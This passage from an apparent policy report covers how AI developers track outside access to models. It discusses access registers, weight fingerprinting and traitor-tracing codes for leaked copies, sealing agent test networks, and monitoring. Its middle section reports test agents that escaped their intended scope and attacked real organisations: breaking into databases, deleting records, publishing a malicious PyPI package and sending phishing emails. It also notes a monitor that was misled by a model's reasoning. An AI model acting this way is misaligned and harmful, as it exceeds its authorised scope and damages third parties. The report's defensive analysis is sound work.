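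The calculation treats users as independent, but cases will cluster in careless organisations, where one person shares a login and the rest copy them. For the same average rate, this makes a year with no cases somewhat more likely, and also a year with many. The calculation also leaves out the developer's own suppliers. The person in Bloomberg's account had worked for one of these, so a count of Glasswing members' employees would have missed them.

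Lindner concluded that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. That is plausible, but the group's access doesn't prove it. The group reportedly had a member with a contractor's permission, and a foreign intelligence service would have needed its own way in.

A developer with 10,000 users should therefore plan for onward transfer of access and try to limit how long each case lasts. Ten cases a year that each last two weeks add up to 140 days of unauthorised use. If the developer finds each one within a day, the total is at most ten days. Named users and short-lived keys help, but the developer also needs to know who should have access.

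### The register

For the register, a spreadsheet with 200 company names isn't enough, because an investigator usually starts from the other end, with a key or a network address, and has to find the person responsible. Each entry should contain at least the following:

| Part of the entry | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Legal name, owners, and a responsible person and deputy with phone numbers that work at night |
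| Approval | Tier and exact models, who approved them, and the date the approval ends |
| Users | Each person's name and employer, including subcontractors' staff |
| Keys | An identifier for each key, its project, permitted addresses and spending limit, and the dates of issue, expiry and last use |
| Copies | The copy's fingerprint, the processors that may run it, the building, and the date somebody last confirmed that it was there |
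| Agents | The machine, the person who started the agent, its task, and how to stop it |

The developer should enter its own suppliers and testers in the register in the same way as outside recipients. It should record the identifiers of keys but never the keys themselves, because anyone who stole the register could otherwise use every account in it. Even without keys, an attacker could learn from the register which organisations have the model and whom to impersonate, so few employees should be able to read all of it.

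A register starts going out of date on the first day, so the developer has to compare it regularly with the keys its systems have issued and the keys used on its servers. For hosted access, software can do this every night for all 600 keys. The spot check of 20 keys before each enlargement is much weaker, because even if all 20 are in the register, as many as 14% of the keys, or roughly 80, could still be missing from it.

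A key that is in use but missing from the register is the most urgent finding. The developer should block it first and investigate afterwards, unless its holder is clearly dealing with an emergency. The developer should also revoke any registered key that nobody has used for a month, since losing it won't disrupt the hospital's work. Automatic key replacement calls for some care here, because the software will renew keys even for projects that everyone has forgotten.

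Projects are often forgotten after a change of plan. A hospital, for example, might set up one project, find that it was the wrong one, and move to another. OpenAI asks customers who switch to confirm whether the old set-up should be kept or removed, and to treat the new one as not ready while a removal is pending. This is sensible because the old project may still have reduced refusals and a working key while everyone's attention is on the new one.

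Access through a cloud marketplace takes more effort to track. Daybreak customers on Amazon's Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval, but Amazon runs the servers. A developer in this position needs the marketplace to regularly send it a list of the accounts that have used the model, so it can compare them with the accounts it approved.

A developer can track encrypted copies of a model by requiring a new key for each copy every week and counting the requests. If two machines request a key for the same copy, somebody may have duplicated it. If no request arrives, the machine may be broken, or somebody may have taken it away to work on it, so the developer should phone the responsible person the same day. A copy on a disconnected network can't send requests, so a named official has to confirm periodically that it is still in place.

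The US military has long experience of this kind of counting, but it went badly in Ukraine. American rules require officials to track some of the military equipment given to other countries by serial number, such as shoulder-fired missiles and night-vision equipment, because it is sensitive and easy to carry off. The Defense Department's Inspector General reported in a January 2024 evaluation that, as of 2 June 2023, inventories were late for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of such equipment in Ukraine (59% by value).

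The Inspector General found that the department had improved since the full-scale invasion began. But it had few staff in the country, they couldn't travel freely in a war, and it had no procedure for doing inventories in a hostile environment until December 2022. It also lacked good checks on the data in its database. For more than half of this equipment by value, the department couldn't show on time that nobody had diverted it. A late inventory does not mean that a weapon is missing, and the evaluation did not try to establish whether anyone had diverted any.

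Two months later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that officials sometimes recorded equipment in transit as delivered weeks before it reached Ukraine, because the guidance didn't clearly define when a delivery was complete. A developer can make the same mistake by marking a copy as "installed" on the day it sends the disk. The register should have separate dates for when the developer sent the copy, when the recipient confirmed its arrival, and when the intended machine first requested a key.

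AI developers have some advantages over the Pentagon in tracking what they hand over, since software can report its location, unlike a missile, and most data centres aren't in war zones. But both have too few people to carry out inspections in person. If each copy of a model is checked once a year and each visit takes two working days, including travel, ten copies need 20 days of work a year. Two hundred need 400, or nearly two full-time inspectors, and a company busy connecting new customers will be tempted to postpone those visits. The developer should track the share of its copies that are overdue for a check, and ship no more while that share is rising.

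## Marking each copy so that a leak can be traced

In late January 2024 an anonymous user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unannounced language model on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it beat every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark. Some users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. On 31 January, in a post reproduced in TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak Miqu 70B and Mistral 70B* (2024), Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

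VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* quotes Mensch describing the leaked copy as "quantised (and watermarked)". A quantised model stores its weights as less precise numbers so that it can run on cheaper machines, and a watermarked model contains a hidden mark. Mensch didn't say that the mark had led Mistral to the customer's employee who leaked it, and the customer may have admitted the leak. If every customer's copy had the same mark, it could only have shown that the model was Mistral's.

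### What the developer needs to find out

When a model appears that may be a leaked copy, the developer wants to know whether it is the developer's own model or a further-trained version of it, and which recipient's copy it came from. The available evidence depends on whether the developer can download the weights, as anyone could with Miqu, or can only query the model through a website.

| Question | If the developer can get the weights | If it can only send questions |
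|---|---|---|
| Is this our model? | Compare the two sets of weights | Ask secret questions that only our model answers in a particular way |
| Is it derived from our model? | Look for similarities that separate training would not produce | Check whether its answers agree with ours unusually often |
| Whose copy is it? | Read a mark that differs from copy to copy | Ask secret questions that each copy answers differently |

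Marking matters most for the few recipients that get encrypted copies, but the developer should also mark the copies on its own servers and on each cloud company's servers.

### Secret questions and answers

A developer can mark a model by training it to give unusual answers to a set of secret questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, describe a method that works as follows:

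1. A language model writes thousands of short, ordinary-looking pieces of English, each 16 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.) These are the questions.
2. For each question, the developer ranks the words its own model might produce next. It sets aside the likeliest words, which together have an 80% chance, and picks one at random from the next three on the list.
3. The developer trains the model to give the chosen word. It mixes in ordinary text and keeps pulling the weights back towards their original values, so that the model otherwise behaves much as before.
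4. If a suspicious model turns up, the developer sends it the questions and counts how many of the secret answers come back.

In an invented example, the question might begin "On a wet Sunday afternoon the children decided to". An ordinary model would probably continue with "play" or "stay", while the marked model continues with "bake", which is sensible but uncommon. Before the training, the chosen words had an average probability of 1.4%. Earlier methods used random answers, which damaged the model's general performance once there were more than about 256.

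Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 such pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, without significantly lowering its scores on standard tests. When they inserted 8,192 pairs and then trained the model further on other material, more than 60% of the pairs still worked.

A developer needs a lot of pairs because whoever runs the suspicious model sees each question, so the developer should assume that it can use each one only once. A larger number also makes a coincidence less likely. Suppose the developer asks M questions and gets m secret answers, each of which it had picked at random from k candidates. As long as the picks stayed secret, the chance that an unrelated model does this well is at most

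exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²).

With k = 3, 12 secret answers out of 20 give an upper bound of about 6% on the chance of a false match, which is far too weak to support an accusation. At the same success rate, 60 out of 100 lower the bound to less than one in a million. At 100 questions per test, 24,576 pairs would last for about 245 tests.

Newer methods rely less on exact answers. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), the mark still worked in three small models after every change the researchers tried, including further training, which often defeated two older methods. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the owner's signature over many natural-looking questions and can reconstruct it even when some answers are missing or unclear. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains the model to organise its conclusions in characteristic ways when it discusses a chosen subject.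 The researchers recognised the marked model in all 57 combinations of models and conditions they tested, and never mistook an unmarked model for a marked one.

A skilled and determined holder can weaken a mark, so a failed test does not clear a suspicious model.

These results may not carry over to the most powerful models. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as the largest model that Nasery and colleagues marked. A bigger model probably has more room for secret pairs, but the developer would have to check this on its own model. The developer should also repeat its safety tests on the marked copies, because the extra training has changed the model.

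Another kind of mark requires no extra training. The 2025 thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* describes how to embed an identifier in a model's weights without changing its answers. This is practical to do for every copy. However, the developer needs the weights to read the identifier, so the mark doesn't help if a thief keeps the weights on a private server and sells access to the model. The developer can use both kinds of mark in the same copy.

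### Testing whether one model descends from another

A thief may train a stolen model further and present it as new. A developer that has both sets of weights can test for this even if it never marked the original.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models have separate origins. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units, and swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Two models trained separately therefore have their units in unrelated orders. Further training changes the units but leaves them where they are. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs tend to sit in the same positions. It then calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing at least as much agreement if the models had separate origins.

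Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its parent, Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu derives from Llama 2, as Mensch had stated in his post. The p-values are exact only if nobody has deliberately disguised the model, but the researchers provide a second, less exact test for disguised models.

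Without the weights, the developer has to compare the models' answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent the same random prompts to a suspicious model and its supposed parent and measured how often both produced the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so they also measured the suspicious model's agreement with several unrelated models. They declared it a descendant only if it agreed with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the others.

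In a trial on more than 600 models, 90–95% of those the test flagged as descendants really were, and it found 80–90% of all descendants. If a developer acted on every positive result, 5 to 10 of every 100 accusations would be false. That is accurate enough for deciding which models to investigate, but not for suing anyone. The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin, and *Stemma* (2026), a newer test, makes the same assumption.

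A competitor can also train a new model on an existing model's answers without having its weights. Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent, so their test would not catch this. The mark in *The Shape of Ownership* can, because the new model picks up patterns from the old one's answers. The mark was detectable even when only 5% of the training material came from the marked subject. It could therefore also be useful to a developer worried about recipients copying its model through hosted access.

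All of a developer's copies descend from the same original, so a test of descent can't tell it which recipient to call.

### Telling 200 copies apart

If each of the 200 recipients in the example had its own copy, the developer could number the copies and write each copy's number into it in binary. Eight bits are enough, because they allow 256 different numbers. For each bit, the developer could choose a secret question with two possible answers, one for 0 and the other for 1.

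Marking each copy works as long as leakers act alone. In *EmbTracker*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a separate mark to each participant in a group that trains a language model together. They report that they could identify a leaked copy nearly 100% of the time just by asking it questions, and that the marks typically lowered the model's performance by 1–2%.

Tracing is much harder when recipients cooperate. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains the problem with film reviewers who each receive a slightly different copy of a film. By picking scenes from several copies, they can assemble a version that matches none of them. If each copy is marked with its number in eight bits, they can even incriminate someone else. Copy 3 carries 00000011 and copy 5 carries 00000101. These marks differ in two places, and if the two holders choose a 0 in both, the result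 is 00000001. The developer would then accuse the innocent holder of copy 1.

A tracing code is a set of much longer marks, designed so that if several recipients mix their copies, the result can still be traced to at least one of them. This works because recipients who cooperate can find a mark only where their copies differ, so they leave it intact wherever all their copies agree.

In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that needs

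m = 100 c² ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

bits. Here c is the largest number of cooperating recipients the code has to withstand, ε is the chance of accusing one particular innocent recipient, and the brackets mean rounding up. For c = 3 and ε = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/ε) is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so the code has 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits. With 200 recipients, the chance of accusing any innocent one is then at most about 0.02%.

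The code traces a leak by scoring how well each recipient's copy matches the leaked one. For each position, the developer secretly chooses a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each copy a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. After finding a leaked copy, the developer checks each position where it has a 1. A recipient whose own copy also has a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and one whose copy has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)) points.

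If p is 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent recipient has a 10% chance of a match and a 90% chance of a mismatch, so their points average out to zero. The guilty recipients score higher, because a rare 1 in the leaked copy must have come from one of them. In the example above, the developer accuses anyone with more than 840 points.

Later work made the codes much shorter. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues found in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that, at typical error rates, the codes need only about a fifth of their original length, although this relies on a statistical approximation. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011) proved in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* that the 100 can be replaced with 23.79 for any group of two or more. The table gives the length for ε = 10⁻⁶.

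| Cooperating recipients | Tardos's code, in bits | Code of Laarhoven and de Weger, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,600 | about 1,310 |
| 3 | 12,600 | about 2,960 |
| 5 | 35,000 | about 8,220 |
| 10 | 140,000 | about 32,900 |

For very large groups of cooperating recipients, their code needs only 4.93% of Tardos's length. The length still grows with the square of the number of cooperating recipients, so it helps to restrict copies to 10 recipients. This limits how many people can cooperate, which a longer code can't do.

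### Do tracing codes work in real models?

In theory, a language model has room for such a code, since 24,576 secret pairs are far more than 2,960 bits. But nobody appears to have shown a Tardos code working in one. The demonstrations so far have used image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories.

In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) used a small classifier of handwritten digits. They gave all the copies the same secret test pictures but trained each copy to give different answers. To find one leaker among 100 users, they needed 18 pictures on average, compared with 600 if each copy had its own set. Needing fewer test questions would help a developer that can use each question only once.

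Larger models turned out to be harder to trace. When somebody merges two copies of a complex model, the result may respond to a secret test picture with an answer that neither copy would have given, which breaks the basic assumption behind the code. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by simulating such mergers while embedding the marks. The method was tested on two classifiers with 20 participants each. By the end of training, it always identified at least one member of a cooperating pair. Against groups of five, it never failed on one classifier but identified nobody in 54% of the trials on the other. Language models may be harder still, because they can answer in many more ways than a classifier.

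Nasery and colleagues come closest for language models, with a simpler scheme. The developer gives each secret pair to about a quarter of the copies, chosen at random. When the suspicious model gives a secret answer, every copy with that pair gets a point, and the developer names the copy with the most points. With 2,048 copies and about 500 pairs in each, this almost always identified one of three recipients who ran their copies side by side and chose which answers to give. The researchers left it to later work to study recipients who both cooperate and train their copies further.

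The scheme attributes a suspicious model to the recipient whose copy has the most points, even if the model has nothing to do with the developer. The developer should therefore establish that the model is its own before trying to trace the copy.

### What a match proves

A match between a leaked model and a hospital's copy shows that the weights probably came from that copy, but not who took them. It could have been an employee, a subcontractor, a burglar, or someone at the developer who handled the copy before delivery. Mensch blamed one employee rather than the customer as a whole, which required knowing more than which copy had leaked.

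The match is also reliable only while the questions stay secret. Anyone who steals the list could train the same answers into another model and make the hospital look guilty. The developer should keep the list apart from the register that links each mark to a recipient, so that a thief needs both. An accused hospital may also suspect that the developer invented the questions afterwards. The developer can rule this out by giving an independent party a hash of the list before shipping any copies. The hash would expose any later change without revealing the questions.

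A false accusation could damage the hospital's reputation and cut off its access to the model in the middle of an attack. The developer would stop looking for the real source of the leak and would lose the trust of other recipients, who would then be less willing to report their own mistakes. Nikolić and colleagues also mention legal action and the cost of withdrawing a legitimate model.

Even a chance of one in a million can add up. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 suspicious models a year against all 200 recipients. That makes 200,000 comparisons, and the chance of at least one false accusation in the year is about 18%. If it first tests for descent and traces only the five models that pass, the chance falls to 0.1%. (The numbers of models are invented.)

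The one-in-a-million figure also depends on assumptions that may fail in practice. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues set their code to that level, but one of the settings they tried still produced false accusations against particular participants. They think the process that improved the secret pictures may have made the answers less independent than the formula requires. A developer that finds a match should examine the recipient's logs, talk to its staff, and wait for other evidence before accusing anyone.

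It should also test its tracing method before it ships anything. One team can prepare altered copies, mixtures of several copies and a few unrelated models, and another team that doesn't know the answers can try to identify the sources. The unrelated models show whether the method leads to accusations even when no copy has leaked. Thirty correct results in a row would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

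A developer can start tracing a leak only after finding the leaked model. By the time Mensch posted, other people had copied Miqu and published an unquantised version. VentureBeat reports that he seems to have left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the files. Mistral could joke about this leak because the model was old. If a leaked model could break into power grids, knowing the source would help the developer close the security gap that let it leak and warn people, but it would not bring the weights back.

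*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same objection to tracing codes and proposes marking copies of image generators so that a combination of them doesn't work at all. That would stop recipients from combining their copies to avoid being traced, but a single recipient could still leak its own copy.

Marks may also discourage people from leaking. Researchers who study tracing codes often treat a 50% chance of identifying the culprit as a sufficient deterrent. That seems plausible for an employee who could lose their career. It seems much less plausible for a foreign intelligence service, which would keep a stolen copy to itself, so the developer could never query the copy to check for a mark.

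## Checking the environment in which an outside operator runs an agent

An honest recipient with good security can still attack a third party by accident. Suppose the hospital in the illustrative example builds a practice copy of its patient database and tells an agent to break into it. If the IT staff forget to cut the practice network off from the internet, and the agent can't reach the copy, it may find another hospital's real database and break into that. Vetting can't prevent this, because nobody at the hospital means harm. The developer may not notice, because it sees the agent's commands but not the network they run on.

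### What went wrong at Irregular

Accidents of this kind happened repeatedly in 2026 in test environments built by Irregular, a company that examines new models for AI developers. Irregular simulates a company's network and hides a secret, called the flag, on one of its machines. The model has to break in and retrieve it. Irregular is an outside operator with much more expertise in cyber attacks than most hospitals have.

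In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cyber tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have reached the internet. These six runs made up three incidents, all involving Irregular's environments.

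Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online without either company knowing.

In four of the six runs, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it. The model extracted passwords and keys and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

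In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions inside the simulation for installing a Python package that didn't exist. It opened an account on PyPI, the public registry from which most programmers install Python packages, and uploaded a malicious package under the missing name. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get into that company's database.

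In the third incident, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, including many from outside its cyber tests, and found nothing else as serious.

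Three other developers had similar incidents with Irregular.

| Developer and model | When it happened | Harm | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Break-ins at outside organisations | Anthropic, in August | About seven months |
| Anthropic, three later models | April at the earliest | Break-ins at three organisations, and a malicious program on 15 systems | Anthropic, on 24 July | Up to about three months |
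| Google, Gemini | May | Break-ins at three companies | Irregular told Google in late July | About two months |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July | Data accessed and a website's database changed | Irregular told Meta, probably in late July | A few weeks |
| OpenAI, model not named | Not stated | Break-in at a website with the same name as the target | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Unknown |

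The details of the Meta and OpenAI cases come from EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular confirmed the four companies' cases were part of the same issue. The companies disclosed their cases over seven weeks, and Google was last, in September.

The organisations under attack could not be relied on to raise the alarm. Anthropic reached two of its first three victims, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious program, but the removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic. As the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out, the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and examined it only after an unrelated event.

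### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to human oversight and says that models targeted the real website in only a handful of runs. It also says that realistic tests sometimes need internet access because real attackers have it. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that staff had not configured the isolation controls for these tests, and mentioned time pressure. Customers typically want results in 48 to 72 hours. The company has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

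Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular gave three different reasons for the matching name: a mistake by its staff, a website too obscure to find, and the possibility that somebody registers a name after the test is built. One of Irregular's proposed remedies, checking the names again before each run, would fix only the last of these.

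Irregular also wrote that the problem came from a single test scenario. That seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents had a different scenario. A better-chosen name might have prevented the attack by Opus 4.7, but not the upload to PyPI or the scan of 9,000 targets. Cutting off internet access would have prevented all three.

### Why written instructions are not enough

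In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its explanation for why the models attacked real companies, after experiments in which it restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. In July, it had leaned towards the view that the models attacked only because the prompt had misled them. If that were so, an accurate prompt would solve much of the problem.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that this was false, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The research model that stopped by itself may have done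 so by chance, because it continued in most restarts.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. But 30% is far too high for an operator to rely on the model's judgement. A clear written scope helps with models like Opus 4.7, but network controls have to enforce it for the others.

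### Why the incident rate does not transfer

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. A hospital can't use this figure to estimate its own risk, partly because the total mixes many different exercises. In most of them, the model may have had an easy target or no reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't say how often it ran the scenario with the matching name. If it ran that scenario 100 times (an invented number), the four bad runs would be 4% of the scenario's runs. The six also include only runs that the first search found, and that search missed the January incident.

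The hospital's agent may also have a different task and different safeguards. In Irregular's exercises, the models had instructions to attack, and the classifiers that normally accompany a released model were off. Anthropic's later tests suggest that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, so a hospital that uses Fable 5 to review its own code is probably safer than these figures suggest. A recipient with Red Team Access is closer to Irregular's situation, since that tier's safeguards blocked none of the attacks when Anthropic tested them.

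The UK's AISI found a much higher rate in its own cyber tests. The agent took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs examined, or about 8%, all with internet access that AISI had allowed on purpose. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Mythos 5 invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to its developers. AISI found that no harm had resulted, and it notified the people and platforms affected.

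With only 122 runs, the true rate under AISI's conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The two rates also measure different things, since an unsanctioned action is not necessarily a successful break-in. An operator that starts 1,000 agent runs a day would expect one incident every three and a half weeks at Anthropic's rate and 82 a day at AISI's. That range is too wide for either rate to be a useful forecast, so the operator does better to check its own network.

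### What to check before an agent starts

The operator should begin by writing down which machines the agent may access, listing them by network address as well as by name because two organisations can have similar names. The document should also forbid actions such as opening accounts, publishing software and emailing people, unless the job requires them. If the agent can't reach its target, it should be required to stop and report the problem. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. Irregular says it gave models the target's internal addresses, but that alone doesn't forbid a model from looking elsewhere.

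A firewall should then block every connection except those on the list. It has to run on a separate machine that the agent can't log into, because an agent with administrator rights could switch off a firewall on its own machine.

An agent that uses a hosted model is harder to seal off from the internet, because it must connect to the developer's servers. The operator can run the program that calls the model outside the sealed network and have it send commands in and receive results through a single channel. The machine that executes the commands then needs no internet connection.

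Neither a diagram of the network nor a signed declaration shows that the block works. Somebody has to try to get out:

1. The developer sets up a harmless public web server and gives the operator two codes.
2. The operator sends the first code from an ordinary office computer. The code should arrive, which confirms that the server is working.
3. The operator tries to send the second code from the agent's machine, using the agent's own account and tools. It should not arrive.
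4. The operator repeats the attempt by other routes, such as a numeric address instead of a name, the newer IPv6 address system, the service that looks up website names, and any internal copy of a public software registry.
5. The operator checks that the agent can reach every machine it is supposed to reach.

The last step matters because Opus 4.7 and the research model both went looking online after they had trouble reaching their intended targets. The developer can read the result in its own server's records, so it doesn't have to rely on the operator's report. The check is meant to catch honest mistakes, and a dishonest operator could get around it by running the test on the wrong machine.

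Suppose each of the 200 recipients in the illustrative example has one agent environment, and 2% of these environments have an open connection by mistake. The chance that at least one environment has an open connection is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. If the test catches nine out of ten such mistakes, the rate falls to 0.2% and the chance to about 33%. The 2% and nine-in-ten rates are invented. Operators should repeat the test after every change to the network and before every run with a powerful agent. A half-hour test would take up about 1% of Irregular's 48 hours.

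The developer could save recipients work by giving them a ready-made sealed environment, which would especially help a hospital without network specialists. But a mistake in that environment would affect all 200 recipients at once, much as Irregular's mistake affected four developers. Before distributing the environment, the developer should have outsiders try to break out of it.

Passing the test shows that the ordinary exits are closed, but a capable agent that is trying to get out might still succeed. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face had exploited a software flaw nobody knew about. Machines with no physical route to the internet are safer for agents of that ability. Attestation can't replace the test, because it doesn't cover firewall settings on other machines.

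Some jobs need internet access, as AISI's tests did. The operator can let the agent read from approved sites and require a person to approve any action that changes the outside world, such as creating an account or sending a message. This slows the agent, but a single approval step might have stopped both the upload to PyPI and the phishing emails.

### Credentials, logs and someone who can stop the run

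*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards for outside testers that other industries already use, including temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the job requires, records of who did what, and agreed rules of engagement. The paper came out in January, before any of the disclosures, and the dangers it describes are mostly leaks and misuse by the testers. An operator can also apply these safeguards to the agent.

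The agent's credentials should be separate from those of any employee and expire when the task ends. Each run in Anthropic's incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the agent needs new credentials every hour and a person can refuse to renew them, a forgotten run will soon lose its access. These limits don't cover credentials the agent finds for itself. Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services to buy a phone number, and in one of Irregular's cases a model found publicly posted credentials.

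Logs should be kept on a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones. They should record the agent's commands and network connections as well as its written reasoning. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's persuasive reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated. Someone also has to read the logs, as Lowenstein Sandler points out.

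The operator must name someone who is awake and able to stop the agent at all times while it runs. A 34-hour run needs at least three people working in shifts. Before launch, the person on duty should start a harmless task, stop it, and check that its programs have ended and its credentials no longer work. The agent also needs a way to abort its task, since the January incident began after a model could not do so.

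In August, after the break-in, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta who may approve running a model with reduced refusals, whether staff had watched the tests live, and what should have cut off unauthorised connections (Blunt Rochester, 2026). A developer should ask an outside operator the same questions before the first run, and request the results of the connection test, the written scope and the phone number of the person on duty. Anthropic has now set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

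### Agent identifiers

If a misconfigured agent attacks a website, the site's owner sees little more than a network address, which may belong to a cloud company with millions of customers. The owner cannot tell that the attacker is an AI agent or whom to contact to stop it.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others can look up. The paper compares this to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one aircraft and also give access to facts about all aircraft of that type. Someone dealing with an agent could check its safety certificates, and an investigator could find out who was responsible for the agent.

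An identifier needs a registry, where people can look it up, and a digital signature that makes it hard to forge. As with the developer's own register, not everyone should see the whole entry. The table shows one sensible way to divide the information.

| Information | Who could look it up |
|---|---|
| That this is an AI agent, and an emergency contact who can stop it | Anyone the agent contacts |
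| The model, its developer and its safety certificates | Anyone the agent contacts |
| What the agent has permission to do, and until when | The owner of a system it wants to use |
| The organisation and the employee who started it | The developer, and investigators with a legal reason |
| Past incidents involving the same set-up | The developer and investigators |

The hospital's outgoing gateway could attach the signed identifier to each connection. The receiving website would check the signature, look up the entry and refuse the agent if it lacked permission. PyPI, for example, could refuse to open an account for an agent that isn't authorised to publish software.

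However, identifiers would probably have helped little in the Irregular incidents. An operator that believes its network has no way out has no reason to fit an outgoing gateway. The victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the attacks, so they would have had no reason to look up an identifier. An attacker can also leave the identifier off, and websites can't treat unmarked traffic as suspicious until most honest agents carry one. Identifiers are more useful when an agent is supposed to be online, as in AISI's tests.

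Government work on the subject is at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST asked for comments on how organisations should identify their agents, limit what each may do, and trace an agent's actions to a responsible person. It mainly considered existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program use part of somebody's account without having their password. The paper only proposes a project, and it concentrates on agents inside organisations. The project could therefore help a hospital tell its own agents apart before it helps outsiders whom those agents have attacked.

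### Agents with no supervisor

All these checks depend on a developer knowing the operators and being able to require something of them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread rapidly in early 2026 without that relationship. Anyone could download it, install it on a computer and connect it to their email, files and messaging apps, and nobody vetted the users or inspected their networks.

OpenClaw's control panel is meant to be accessible only from the owner's computer. On 31 January 2026, the security company Censys counted 21,639 installations that were reachable from the public internet. Many of them required a secret token, so a stranger who could reach one could not necessarily take it over. But around the same time, the project's maintainers had to fix a flaw that let an attacker steal the token by getting the owner to open a malicious link. Each owner then had to install the fix.

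Irregular corrected its configuration the same day, according to its chief executive, and it knew which customers to call. No one had a list of who owned the OpenClaw installations. Even with a list, a team phoning 100 owners a day would have needed more than seven months to reach all 21,639. Many installations relied on a hosted model, so the model's developer could block an account if it noticed something wrong. When an owner connects the agent to an open-weight model on their own machine, nobody else can stop it remotely.

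## Monitoring use after the transfer

With hosted access, every request goes through servers run by the developer or a cloud company, so in principle someone can see everything the recipients ask for. The difficulty is deciding which of a million requests a day to look at. Suppose a thief has stolen a login from the hospital's security team in the illustrative example. The developer could catch the thief as follows:

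1. A classifier checks each request before the model answers, and usually checks the answer too. It blocks anything that looks dangerous.
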